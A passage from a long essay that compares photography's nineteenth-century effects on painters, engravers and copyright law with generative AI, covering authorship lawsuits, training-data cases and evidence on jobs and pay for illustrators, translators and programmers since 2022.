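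In the House of Lords, Earl Stanhope worried that two people might photograph the Colosseum from the same spot and get similar results, making it impossible to prove which picture was a copy. The Lord Chancellor replied that light and position would hardly ever be exactly the same. The Fine Arts Copyright Act became law on 29 July 1862. It protected paintings, drawings and photographs for the maker's life plus seven years if they were "original". Deazley says no earlier British statute had set that condition in that form.

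In the United States the issue was constitutional, because Congress may grant copyright only to "authors" for their "writings". In January 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied it, and Sarony sued. The company argued that a photograph merely reproduced the features of a person or thing, so it had no author.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). It defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and asked whether the picture embodied Sarony's own original conception. The trial court had found that he posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drew out the expression he wanted. On those facts, the Court held that Sarony was the author. The company had also argued that ordinary photographs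 involved no originality. The Court said this might be true, but that on this question "we decide nothing".

They relied partly on an English case from the year before, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had agreed with the captain of the Australian cricketers to photograph his team, and sent an employee to a country town to take the picture. When someone pirated it, the owners sued as its authors and lost. The judges held that the author of a photograph is the person who puts the sitters in position and actually forms the picture, which in this case was the employee. Ordering the photograph and owning the negative did not make the studio's owners its authors.

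### Who is the author of a generated picture?

American officials and judges must now apply these ideas to generative AI. In the simplest case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, the lower courts agreed, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) concludes that an AI system apparently cannot be an author in American law. That leaves open whether the person using the system can be its output's author.

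The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report on copyrightability that people can hold copyright in what they themselves write, draw or arrange, even if the finished work also contains generated material. It also concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors.

Jason Allen is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that he applied for copyright that September without disclosing that he had used AI. The Copyright Office already knew about the picture because of the prize, and it refused his application. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts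 Still Aren’t Enough*, Allen argues that he wrote more than 600 prompts and that using AI is no different from using a camera, and he cites Sarony's case. In a January 2026 brief, the Office asked the court to rule against him. The case was still pending in late May 2026.

Allen's comparison is reasonable up to a point. Sarony did not draw any part of his portrait of Wilde, and plenty of photographers have put less work into a picture than Allen did. But the justices in *Burrow-Giles* considered where the picture came from, not how hard Sarony had worked. He had arranged the sitter, the cloth and the light himself before the camera recorded them. Someone who types a prompt describes a picture, and the system works out the arrangement. In that respect Allen is more like the owners of the London studio, who knew what they wanted and sent somebody else to make it.

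His best reply is that those owners placed one order, while he saw hundreds of results and kept asking for changes. A photographer who takes a hundred frames and prints one also chooses from what a machine produced. After enough rounds of changes, a picture could follow one person's taste quite closely.

Rendu's test from 1862 helps here. Stanhope was worried because two photographers who made all the same choices would get nearly the same picture. Differences between photographs of the same subject therefore come largely from the photographers' choices. But someone who enters the same prompt twice in an image generator will normally get two different pictures, so at least some of the variety comes from the machine. The Copyright Office seems to have the better argument about pictures made from prompts alone. Users who supply their own drawing, or repaint parts of the result, have a much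 stronger claim.

Hérold's dilemma also remains. If 600 prompts were enough to establish authorship, a court would have to explain why six were not. The number of prompts would be no better a measure of authorship than the minutes a photographer spent on a pose.

### Photographs of other people's pictures

Courts were much less hesitant when photographers were themselves accused of copying. The French law of 1793 mentioned only engraving as a way to reproduce a painting, and in 1831 a Paris court allowed someone to copy a painting in bronze because sculpture was a separate art. Judges gradually gave up this narrow reading, and on 6 February 1862 the Tribunal of the Seine ruled that microscopic photographs of paintings and engravings made without the artist's consent were counterfeits. The same tribunal had rejected Mayer and Pierson's claim less than a month earlier, so for about two months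 Paris photographers were counterfeiters if they copied paintings but had no protection against people who copied their photographs.

The leading English case concerned an engraving of Rosa Bonheur's *Horse Fair*. Photographers had been pirating the prints of Ernest Gambart, a London dealer, since at least 1859, and he sued one of them. In *Gambart v. Ball* (1863) the Chief Justice held that photographing a print was a way of copying it, and the three other judges agreed. An American judge quoted the English judges in *Rossiter v. Hall* (1866) and warned that if photographs did not count as copies, photographers could also reproduce whole books and authors would have no protection.

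These rulings helped to create a market in which photographers paid painters for permission to reproduce their pictures. In 1888 the London agent of Adolphe Braun and Company, a Paris firm, prosecuted a gallery for selling pirated copies of its photographs. According to a newspaper report reprinted by Luminous-Lint, the firm regularly bought the right to photograph celebrated pictures at the Salon from the artists.

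None of this helped the miniaturists. A photographer who took a banker's portrait had not copied anyone's miniature, even if the banker would otherwise have ordered one, so even a very strict copyright law would have given the miniaturist no grounds to sue.

### Training on earlier work

The comparison between cameras and AI does not hold for training. A camera needs no existing pictures to work, but developers build a generative model by copying very large numbers of existing texts or images and adjusting the model until it can predict or reconstruct them. They could use only licensed works or works whose copyright has expired, but they would still need earlier work.

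Artists learn from earlier art too. The photographer O. G. Rejlander, for example, posed a Madonna in the manner of the painter Sassoferrato. But his camera didn't depend on earlier art, and would have worked just as well pointed at a tree.

Victorian judges could ban photographs of engravings without affecting the portrait studios, where most photographers earned their living. But a ruling that AI developers need permission to train on other people's work would affect nearly everything they sell. If the courts rule in their favour, writers and illustrators could gain a bargaining power over AI companies that miniaturists never had over photographers.

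In the United States, most of these disputes depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, why the defendant copied the work and whether the copying harms the market for it. Courts first ruled on fair use in AI cases in 2025, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), and the results were mixed.

Thomson Reuters won an early victory against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from its legal database, Westlaw, to build a rival research tool. The dispute was largely over headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors add to judgments. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that the judge reviewed 2,830 headnotes himself and found strong evidence that 2,243 had been copied. He ruled that the copying was not fair use. The ruling may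 not apply to chatbots, because Ross's product competed directly with Westlaw and was not generative AI.

Book authors had a more mixed result against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 per book.

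Illustrators brought the first class action against companies that make image generators, including Stability AI and Midjourney, in January 2023, and are still waiting for the main hearing. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has now set it for 29 September 2027, after the artists asked for a new schedule. By comparison, Mayer and Pierson's case went from the first ruling to the last in less than eleven months. Photographers now also complain of copying. The claimant in Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* is a company that photographs cars.

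The old rule against copying still applies to what a model produces, provided that the result looks enough like a particular work. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney has tried to narrow the suit. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive book covers from his art, but according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, the judge dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his pictures. An artist who loses a commission to a generated picture that resembles no particular work is in much the same position as the miniaturist who lost the banker.

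At least one court has doubted how far older cases can guide it. The film producer Alcon is suing Tesla over a promotional image that Alcon believes Tesla made with AI. The court, citing *Bartz*, observed that case law from before the technological revolution "might be of limited utility in the current era", as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

### What copyright did for incomes

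Copyright did little to create photographers' jobs. England and Wales had thousands of photographers before the Act of 1862 first protected photographs. Most of them sold portraits to their sitters, and nobody had reason to copy a shilling portrait of a servant. Copyright was useful for pictures that strangers wanted to buy, such as portraits of Palmerston or views of Egypt, but a photographer had to register a picture at Stationers' Hall in London before he could sue anyone for copying it.

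Winning did not necessarily bring in much money either. Burrow-Giles had sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies of Sarony's portrait of Wilde, and the court awarded Sarony $610, less than a cent a copy. The ruling may have been worth more to him as a deterrent. In 2011 Mylène Carrière, writing in the Luxembourg magazine *forum*, described the payments authors received for the use of their images as almost symbolic, but she gave no figures.

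For painters, control over access to a picture could matter as much as the law. John Martin claimed to have made more than £21,000 from prints of his paintings between 1826 and 1840, when British law gave paintings no copyright of their own. Deazley suggests that painters could charge for reproduction because engravers needed access to the canvas, and because the Acts covering engravings gave painters some indirect protection. An illustrator who shows work online to attract customers gives up that control, since anyone can download the picture, so she depends on copyright far more than Martin did.

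Even a secure right did not always benefit the artist. Rideau explains that from 1842 until 1910, a French painter who sold a canvas also gave the buyer the right to reproduce it, unless the contract reserved that right for the painter. Famous painters could presumably insist on keeping it, but a painter who badly needed the sale could not. Gambart's victory likewise protected his investment as a publisher but not engravers' jobs, because publishers could still use authorised photographs of paintings instead of engravings.

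The Copyright Office's position on prompts may preserve some paid work. A company that wants exclusive rights in a cartoon character has a reason to hire a person to draw it, or at least to redraw what a machine produced. But much intellectual work has no resale value to protect. Someone who pays for legal advice or a software fix wants it to be correct, and is unlikely to care whether it can be copyrighted.

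The Anthropic settlement is also a poor guide to future earnings. It was one-time compensation for piracy, and many authors have to share it with their publishers. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the authors nothing more for training.

A broader legal theory, called market dilution, would treat competition itself as a harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence. But he suggested that training might not be fair use if it let a company flood the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a particular author. If courts accept this theory, writers could use copyright to seek payment for customers they lose to AI as well as for passages it copies. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled in 2026.

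## How the comparison came to be made with AI, 2001 to 2026

Jason Allen argued in court that using an image generator is like using a camera. More than twenty years earlier, Aaron Hertzmann, now a scientist at Adobe, had made a similar claim about painting software in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Rendering in Artistic Styles* (2001). One of his programs made a photograph look like a hand-made painting. It painted a rough version in broad strokes, then used smaller and smaller brushes wherever the result differed too much from the photograph. Another program reworked a photograph in roughly the style of a scanned painting.

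Hertzmann asked in the thesis whether this made the artist obsolete. He decided it did not, because skill with a brush does not make someone an artist, and any idea in the finished picture came from the people who built and used the tools. He cited the camera as a precedent. Some people had feared it would replace painters, he wrote, but "only portrait painting became obsolete", and even that still had a place.

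He overlooked the engravers, but he conceded more than most people who made the comparison later, because he named a group of painters who lost out. The software he was defending was also modest, since it needed a person to choose the photograph and the style. One use he had in mind was a feature-length film in the manner of Van Gogh, which as far as he knew nobody had made and which, like copying Arago's hieroglyphs, was not work anyone was being paid to do.

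### From a defence to a forecast

By 2018, in "Can Computers Create Art?", Hertzmann was using photography to predict that AI tools would follow "the same trajectory", from early hostility to full acceptance. He also argued that new technology does not cause net unemployment, because new kinds of work replace the old, as they have through centuries of new machines. People keep worrying because they can picture the jobs they might lose much more easily than jobs nobody has invented yet.

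This is a claim about the whole economy. Total employment could stay the same even if every illustrator lost her work, as long as enough people found jobs elsewhere. One of Hertzmann's own examples also leaves out the people who lost their jobs. Disney replaced its hand-drawn animation with computer animation, and he counts this as growth because animators now have more kinds of work open to them than ever. His later essay, *When Machines Change Art* (2022), adds that Disney laid off the animators who could not learn the new method.

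Hertzmann thought that any tasks artists lost to AI would mostly be mechanical ones that served "societal functions other than artistic expression", and he had already counted portraits among them. This makes the forecast hard to refute, because people can decide afterwards that whatever disappeared was never really art. Most intellectual workers can also take no reassurance from it, because contracts, audits and software fixes all serve functions other than artistic expression.

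### The image generators of 2022

In 2022 Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion let anyone produce a picture by typing a description. Midjourney's community grew to more than ten million users in less than a year, according to *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*. The comparison with photography also spread. John Menick, who writes a newsletter about art and AI, came across it in art journals, Wired and "just about everywhere". Some people turned it into career advice. Aidan Meller, who created the robot artist Ai-Da, told Dazed that those who embraced the new digital realm would do "very, very well".

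The story about Delaroche spread along with the comparison. Hertzmann opened his 2018 history of photography with Delaroche's remark, and *The Cultivated Practices* repeated it, citing him. *When Machines Change Art* moves the scene to 1838, before Daguerre's process was public, and has J. M. W. Turner join Delaroche in calling photography the end of art. The story is convenient because it shows an expert panicking and turning out to be wrong.

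Hertzmann's 2022 essay is more careful about jobs than the 2018 one, because it separates what happens to workers now from what happens over decades. He writes that if someone had asked in 1840 whether photography would hurt jobs for artists, the answer would have been yes, because artists then were people who painted, sculpted or wrote. The answer becomes no only under today's much broader idea of art, which includes people who would not have been counted as artists in 1840.

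Hertzmann has firmer numbers for cinema musicians than anyone has for miniaturists. The first film with a soundtrack came out in 1927, and within a few years 20,000 musicians had lost their jobs playing in movie theatres. Other kinds of work for musicians expanded, but he says he does not know whether the number making a living from music rose or fell. In the 1930s some unions secured a fund for performers put out of work by recordings. He concludes that protecting today's artists is "fundamentally a labor issue, not an art issue".

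In 2023 he published *A Catalog of "AI" Art Analogies*, which covers photography alongside theft, collage, parrots and the lava lamp, some critics' term for AI art that dazzles but means nothing. For each analogy he explains how it is useful, what it implies and how it misleads. He thinks the photography analogy is useful for exposing weak criticism, such as "you just pushed a button!" It implies that AI is one more tool that people will learn to accept, but it is misleading because it dismisses short-term harm and ignores the training data. He acknowledges that his own choice of analogy, like other people's, may reflect an agenda.

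Three years later, Hertzmann described another difference in the interview *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People* (Bauman, 2026). He said photography replaced a lot of painters, but "you could always tell the difference between ...", whereas people often cannot tell whether a picture or a text came from AI. "Always" is a little strong, since Victorian studios sold painted-over photographs on ivory that looked very much like miniatures. But the difference matters for incomes, because someone who would pay extra for human work has to be able to recognise it. Hertzmann also told Bauman that people now reject hand-made pictures that merely look like AI, so an illustrator can lose a sale without having used AI.

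### Prompts as a new art

Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in his MIT Press Reader essay *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* that people may soon regard prompt engineering as an artistic medium, as they came to regard photography. Prompt engineers write and revise requests to an AI system until it produces what they want.

He begins with Delaroche, then says that the camera freed painters to invent Impressionism, Cubism and Surrealism, though the evidence for this is weak. His other arguments depend less on history. He points out that artists have always relied on tools and helpers, from Michelangelo's scaffolding to a novelist's editor. He also argues that asking a language model to "write a poem about sadness" will produce something bland, and that getting a better result takes skill and patience.

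The argument from skill is his best, but photography's history suggests that such a skill may not last. French photographers' chemical recipes mattered much less once manufacturers standardised the materials. Something similar began early with prompts. *The Cultivated Practices* reports that users had to relearn their craft whenever a company updated its model, and that some complained the improved versions made it "too easy" to get good pictures. If part of the skill is making up for a system's faults, that part will lose value as the system improves. Photographers still chose the subject, moment and viewpoint, and people who write prompts would still supply the idea and choose among the results. Whether that is enough for an art is open to dispute, just as it was with the photographer's few decisions.

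Oppenheimer also predicts that human artists will adapt by doing what machines cannot, such as using irony and making conceptual leaps. Lady Eastlake made a similar list of things the camera could not do, and within thirty years better plates had made some of them possible.

Oppenheimer mentions job losses, along with plagiarism, deepfakes and bias, and calls them "problems of governance, not intrinsic arguments against the medium itself". This is a reasonable defence of the medium, since a bad labour market for illustrators does not show that prompts cannot be art. But he does not address the complaint of an illustrator who is worried about her rent, which is not about whether prompts can be art.

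He wrote the essay with AI, which helped him find and verify quotations and suggested some of the prose. He admits he did not know enough art history to write it alone.

### From pictures to proofs

Oppenheimer had already extended the comparison to novelists, poets and screenwriters. In 2026 other writers applied it to mathematics and science. One was Abbas Karimi Rizi, a researcher in Copenhagen affiliated with the Technical University of Denmark and the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science, who did so in a post on his website, abbas.sitpor.org.

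He too starts with the remark, which he describes as attributed to Delaroche. He writes that once cameras could reproduce the look of things, painters could ask better questions, such as how seeing feels and how memory rearranges what it keeps. He thinks something similar may now be happening in mathematics and science. His example is the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve a problem in combinatorics. Gowers concluded that to contribute to mathematics, people would now have to prove something that a language model could not.

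Unlike Oppenheimer, Karimi Rizi then asks what this does to people who are still learning. He suspects research may continue to need humans, "but perhaps fewer of them". A researcher at a rich institution can direct a small team of AI assistants and do work that one person could not once have done. Others have temporary contracts, visas that depend on those contracts, and no access to the best models, which are expensive. He wants to know who becomes freer, who becomes replaceable and "who is left outside the door". Struggling portrait painters in London had a similar problem with access in the 1840s, when few of them could afford a daguerreotype licence.

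On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with results from every area of mathematics, which raised Gowers's bar considerably. A week later the mathematician Sarah Hart responded in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026). She wrote that in a few months AI had become better than almost all humans at proving theorems. She took the threat to jobs seriously, noting that "computer" was once a human job title and that few weavers are left. But she gave three reasons for hope, the first of which was photography.

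She argues that mathematics is a creative art, so its value goes beyond its usefulness. After 1839 anyone who wanted an exact picture could get one from a camera, but art survived because it had never been only about exactness. Photography also made new kinds of art possible, such as the work of Lee Miller and Martin Parr. Like several better-known mathematicians, she thinks mathematics is for more than producing theorems.

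The comparison may reassure mathematicians about their subject, but less so about their salaries. Hart herself says that people in the creative arts "have long had to battle for funding", and if governments and universities came to see mathematics as an art, they might fund it the same way.

Her second reason is that mathematicians have absorbed new machines before. Hart studies groups, a kind of algebraic structure. In the late 1970s mathematicians tested a property by hand for groups of up to twelve elements and proved a theorem about a special case. A generation later she and her students used a computer to test thousands of groups, and the extra data helped them prove more general results. This is a good example of a machine helping an occupation by taking over one of its tasks. But the computer only checked cases, whereas OpenAI's system wrote the proofs.

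Hart's last reason is that mathematics trains people to define their terms, proceed in logical steps and accept nothing without proof. This is more relevant to salaries, since students and governments pay for teaching. But it still doesn't show how many teachers they will pay for, or whether those teachers will have time for research.

### Fear, acceptance and slogans

Emily Doucet attacked Oppenheimer's essay in March 2026, in "nothing new under the sun". She noted that neither he nor his AI system seemed to have found Stephen Bann's work on the Delaroche legend. The error matters to her because it supports a story in which a new technology frightens people, and those who overcome their fear and learn to use it are eventually rewarded. Anyone who tells this story can dismiss criticism as a symptom of fear instead of answering it. Fear even becomes good publicity, because it makes the technology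 seem more powerful.

Doucet calls such tales of acceptance "slogans masquerading as history", a phrase she takes from the art historian and medievalist Sonja Drimmer. Drimmer originally applied it to the claim that the printing press democratised knowledge, in an essay of September 2025 that Axbom (2025) links to. According to UMass (2025), she had also reviewed the "empty rhetoric" with which people promote generative AI as a tool for art historians. Her phrase is quite a good fit for the claim that photography freed painting, a short and memorable claim that leaves out the dealers, railways and paint tubes.

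Doucet suggests other lessons for people who insist on using the precedent. The French state bought the daguerreotype so that citizens could use it freely. Photographic companies later relied on materials mined far from where customers used them. Towards the end of the century, a few companies gained increasing control of the business. These facts fit Karimi Rizi's worry about who owns the models much better than Oppenheimer's optimism.

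Her final lesson is that photography displaced no other way of making pictures, and that artists did not become photographers. She goes too far, since some miniaturists took up the camera and engravers lost their trade to it.

Other writers have drawn more cautious conclusions. Menick cites Hans Rooseboom, a curator and scholar of photography, who found that the camera hardly hurt Dutch artists and that miniature painting in the Netherlands was already declining before 1839. Rooseboom admits that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned, so his view is as hard to prove as the usual one. Menick thinks the two technologies are comparable mainly because their effects on art are hard to predict. In *What Is AI Doing To Art?*, published in Noema, Lois Rosson, a historian of science and technology, infers from the example of photography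 that the argument over AI art will not end quickly and that the usual cultural gatekeepers will not settle it. This fits what happened after 1839, when sitters and judges made their decisions long before museums did.

### Naming what the two have in common

In a paper for a 2026 machine-learning workshop, Qadri and colleagues separate structural from contingent consequences. They also propose making such comparisons more precise by identifying the site, meaning the particular human practice that a technology enters; its governing logic, the principle on which it works there; and the mechanism that carries out the logic.

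Their examples come from libraries rather than art. An index and a language model share a site because both help people find information, but they differ in logic. An index points the reader to a page with an author and an address, while a language model composes an answer from statistical patterns in its training text, and the reader may never see a source. A card catalogue and a search engine share a logic but differ in mechanism. The site matters because one invention can have different effects in different places. The telegraph brought the short factual dispatch to news reporting, and in commodity markets it helped to create modern financial speculation.

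The camera's effects also varied by trade. It took customers from portrait miniaturists and eventually from engravers, but it was little threat to a painter of Napoleon's campaigns. A comparison with photography could therefore mean at least three different things, with different outcomes for the workers involved.

A camera can only record what is in front of it, but an image generator can make lifelike pictures of invented scenes. Because photography could not supply these, Meissonier's customers had to buy them from a painter.

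### Four conclusions from one history

People who cite the camera draw four conclusions from it, often in the same paragraph. Each depends on different facts about the nineteenth century.

| Conclusion | Who argues for it | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The activity will survive | Hart, Karimi Rizi | People went on painting for reasons that the camera did not affect |
| Its practitioners will keep their living | Meller, for those who adapt | What the painters at work in 1839 earned afterwards, especially those who sold likenesses |
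| A new art will appear | Oppenheimer, Hertzmann | What photographers controlled, and how their work came to count as art |
| Present objections are naive | Oppenheimer; Hertzmann, for some of them | What photography's critics predicted, and how often they were right |

The claim of survival is the easiest to support, but anyone making it still has to give a reason that applies to the new case. Hart gives one by comparing mathematics to climbing a mountain, which people enjoy even though a helicopter would reach the top sooner. This explains why people would go on doing mathematics, but since the climber gets most of the benefit, it gives others little reason to pay mathematicians.

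We would need records of individual careers to draw a conclusion about livelihoods, and hardly any exist. Hertzmann observes that many more people make pictures now than in 1840, but most of them are not paid for it, so his observation cannot replace those records.

The idea that a new art may appear has better historical support, since photography became one. But that took decades, and most of the new artists were not the people who had lost work. For example, the South Kensington Museum's purchase of Julia Margaret Cameron's prints did not help miniature painters who had lost their sitters.

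As a quick test, Hertzmann suggests in his catalogue that a criticism is perhaps naive if people could have said the same thing about photography. This test works only if the earlier criticism was wrong. Some were, including the complaint that the machine did all the work. But he also lists "this will replace artists", and a miniaturist who said that in 1845 was right about his own trade. Hertzmann also admits that his examples are mostly inventions that succeeded, which makes their critics look worse than a fuller list might.

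He also discounts such criticism because he thinks people who say that AI will make art worse are really worried about jobs. He is probably often right about their motives, but an engraver who denied that photographs were art could have had a trade to protect and still have had a sound argument. The objection that AI companies trained their systems on other people's work without permission is not naive even by Hertzmann's quick test, because nobody could have made it about a camera.

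## What has happened to paid intellectual work since 2022

Hardly anyone recorded what individual painters earned after 1839. Payroll companies, tax authorities and online marketplaces now collect such records every month for people whose work AI can do. As with the portrait trade, the quantities that matter are how much work customers buy, what they pay for it, how many people make a living from it, and what those people earn. Few studies measure more than two of these, so the evidence on each occupation has to come from several sources.

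### Pictures for sale

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license instead of commissioning their own. In December 2022, one of the largest stock platforms began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it still banned them in some parts of its catalogue, such as images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a separate market and compared the markets that allowed AI-generated images with those that did not.

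The newest estimates, from Goldberg (2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*), show that the market grew quickly while the people already in it did worse. Artists produced 136 per cent more images than they would have without the change of policy, and total sales rose by 82 per cent, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent. On these figures, a market that once had 100 sales a month, all of images made without AI, would now have 182, of which 72 would be of such images.

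Price changes did not contribute to this, because the platform charges the same for every image and did not change its policy when AI arrived. Artists get 33 per cent of the net price of each licence, so when sales fell by 28 per cent, the total earnings of artists working without AI on the platform fell by about as much. The number of these artists who were active fell by 29 per cent, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. But Goldberg thinks the weaker artists left. If they had been selling less than average, their departure alone should have raised the average, so the artists who stayed probably lost some sales too.

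The comparison group is the study's main weakness. Many artists sell in several markets, so an artist who loses sales in an open market may upload more pictures to a closed one, which changes the closed market too. The figures also cover only one platform and do not show what happened to artists who left it. Some may have lost their living and others given up a sideline.

Human-made pictures of people held up better than human-made pictures of other subjects. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in an image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this is harder to provide when AI has generated the face. Miniaturists lost the work of making likenesses to photographers, who now seem to have some protection from AI in the same kind of work.

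Data on stock images don't show what happened to the price of commissioned pictures, but the AI substitute for a commission was very cheap from the start. According to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), NovelAI, an early commercial generator of anime-style images, charged $10 a month for about 200 pictures, or five cents each. After the model leaked, anyone could download it and make pictures in seconds for free. An illustrator who draws anime-style pictures for a fee cannot compete on price, so she needs customers who want something the generator does not supply.

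One possibility is proof that a person made the picture. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, considers such proof economically important if audiences value human-made work. The evidence from the stock platform is discouraging, since every AI image there was labeled and customers still bought them in large numbers. But a company illustrating a web page may care less about whether a person made the picture than someone buying a portrait of her daughter would.

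### Translators and freelance writers

Translators faced competition from machines years before ChatGPT. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that after Google Translate became a mobile app in 2010, translator employment fell in the parts of the United States where more people used it. In the full study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets. They also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method meant to isolate differences in app use that are unrelated to local demand for translators, because places with heavy use may differ in other ways that affect translators. Their evidence is mostly about an older and much worse kind of machine translation, so a tool did not have to match professionals to reduce demand for them.

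Pay has fallen sharply for at least some translators since 2022. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, describes how agencies stopped paying freelancers to translate from scratch and instead pay them to correct machine translations, a job known as post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one large agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video for translation to $1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal and academic texts said that agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half.

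Post-editing can also be slow when done properly. Mark Rawson, who works between Chinese and English in Taiwan, has to read the original and the machine's version side by side, and called the work "two or three times harder than pure translation". Many experienced translators refuse such jobs, and less skilled people take them. Victorian studios also gave weak miniaturists photographs to finish. The better firms paid their colourists well, whereas post-editors are taking a large pay cut. Some companies have started to publish machine translations without paying anyone to check them.

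These interviews come from a journalist's research for a book, so they show what can happen but not how often. The employment figures are consistent with the interviews. Translators' and interpreters' share of American jobs has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures cover only employees. For freelancers, the Financial Times cites an Oxford Internet Institute index in which new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

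None of these series has a comparison group, and the recent fall in the number of American translators began about five years ago, before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI cannot explain all of it. But post-editing rates are direct evidence of machine translation's effect on pay, because agencies cut them when they introduced it. The amount of translated text has surely grown, since anyone with a phone can now have a page translated for free.

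There is less evidence on freelance writers, and it is older. Goldberg and Lam report that the first before-and-after studies of generative AI found the largest effects in coding and writing jobs that were easy to automate. These studies date from soon after ChatGPT's launch, and before-and-after comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. A drop in the number of writing jobs also does not measure what a particular writer earned that year, since she may have found other clients. Later research has followed salaried writers, such as journalists and marketing staff, more closely than freelancers.

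### Programmers

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. In early data from Anthropic, more than a third of the requests to its Claude models concerned computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 3.4 per cent of American workers. If AI were going to destroy a large occupation quickly, programming seemed the most likely one.

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, the most ever and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen also estimates output per developer by dividing the price-adjusted value of American software by the number of developers. It grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Employment could still rise because total software output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year.

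Bessen compares developers only with their own past, so his figures show that the occupation grew, but not how much it would have grown without AI. Crane and Soto (2026), at the Federal Reserve, tried to answer that question in *AI and Coder Employment*. They used a monthly household survey to follow all occupations in which programming is an important skill. They compared the number of coders with the number there would have been if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce as it grew or shrank. A slump in the technology industry would lower this benchmark, so it could not be mistaken for a problem specific to coders.

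Coder employment was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, after adjusting for how the coders' industries were doing. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* puts the group at about 3.7 per cent of American workers, or roughly six million people, so the slowdown means roughly 180,000 fewer new jobs a year. This kind of slowdown is easy to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to lose a job.

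Bessen calls growth in developer jobs robust, while Crane and Soto's Federal Reserve study describes a sharp slowdown. Job titles probably explain some of the difference. Bessen counts only software developers, but Crane and Soto also include computer programmers, a title that has been declining for decades. When a company renames a programmer a developer, Bessen's count goes up and theirs stays the same. Crane and Soto also treat November 2022 as the turning point, so anything else that affected coders in particular around that time would look like an effect of AI.

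More recent figures suggest a partial recovery. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, found that American job advertisements for software developers had risen by almost 15 per cent since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 per cent over the same period. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in developer advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. The rise in advertisements may overstate any rise in hiring, however, because AI has made advertisements easier to write and employers may post some that they do not much intend to fill.

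### Young workers in the United States

The emphasis on senior staff fits the best-known study of AI and employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) first published *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August 2025 and updated it a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American companies. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared workers of different ages across the groups.

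Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent. People under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

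Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in these jobs were leaving their employers less often than before. Pay hardly changed. Starting salaries for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI, although ADP's figures for base pay leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a good deal in highly paid occupations.

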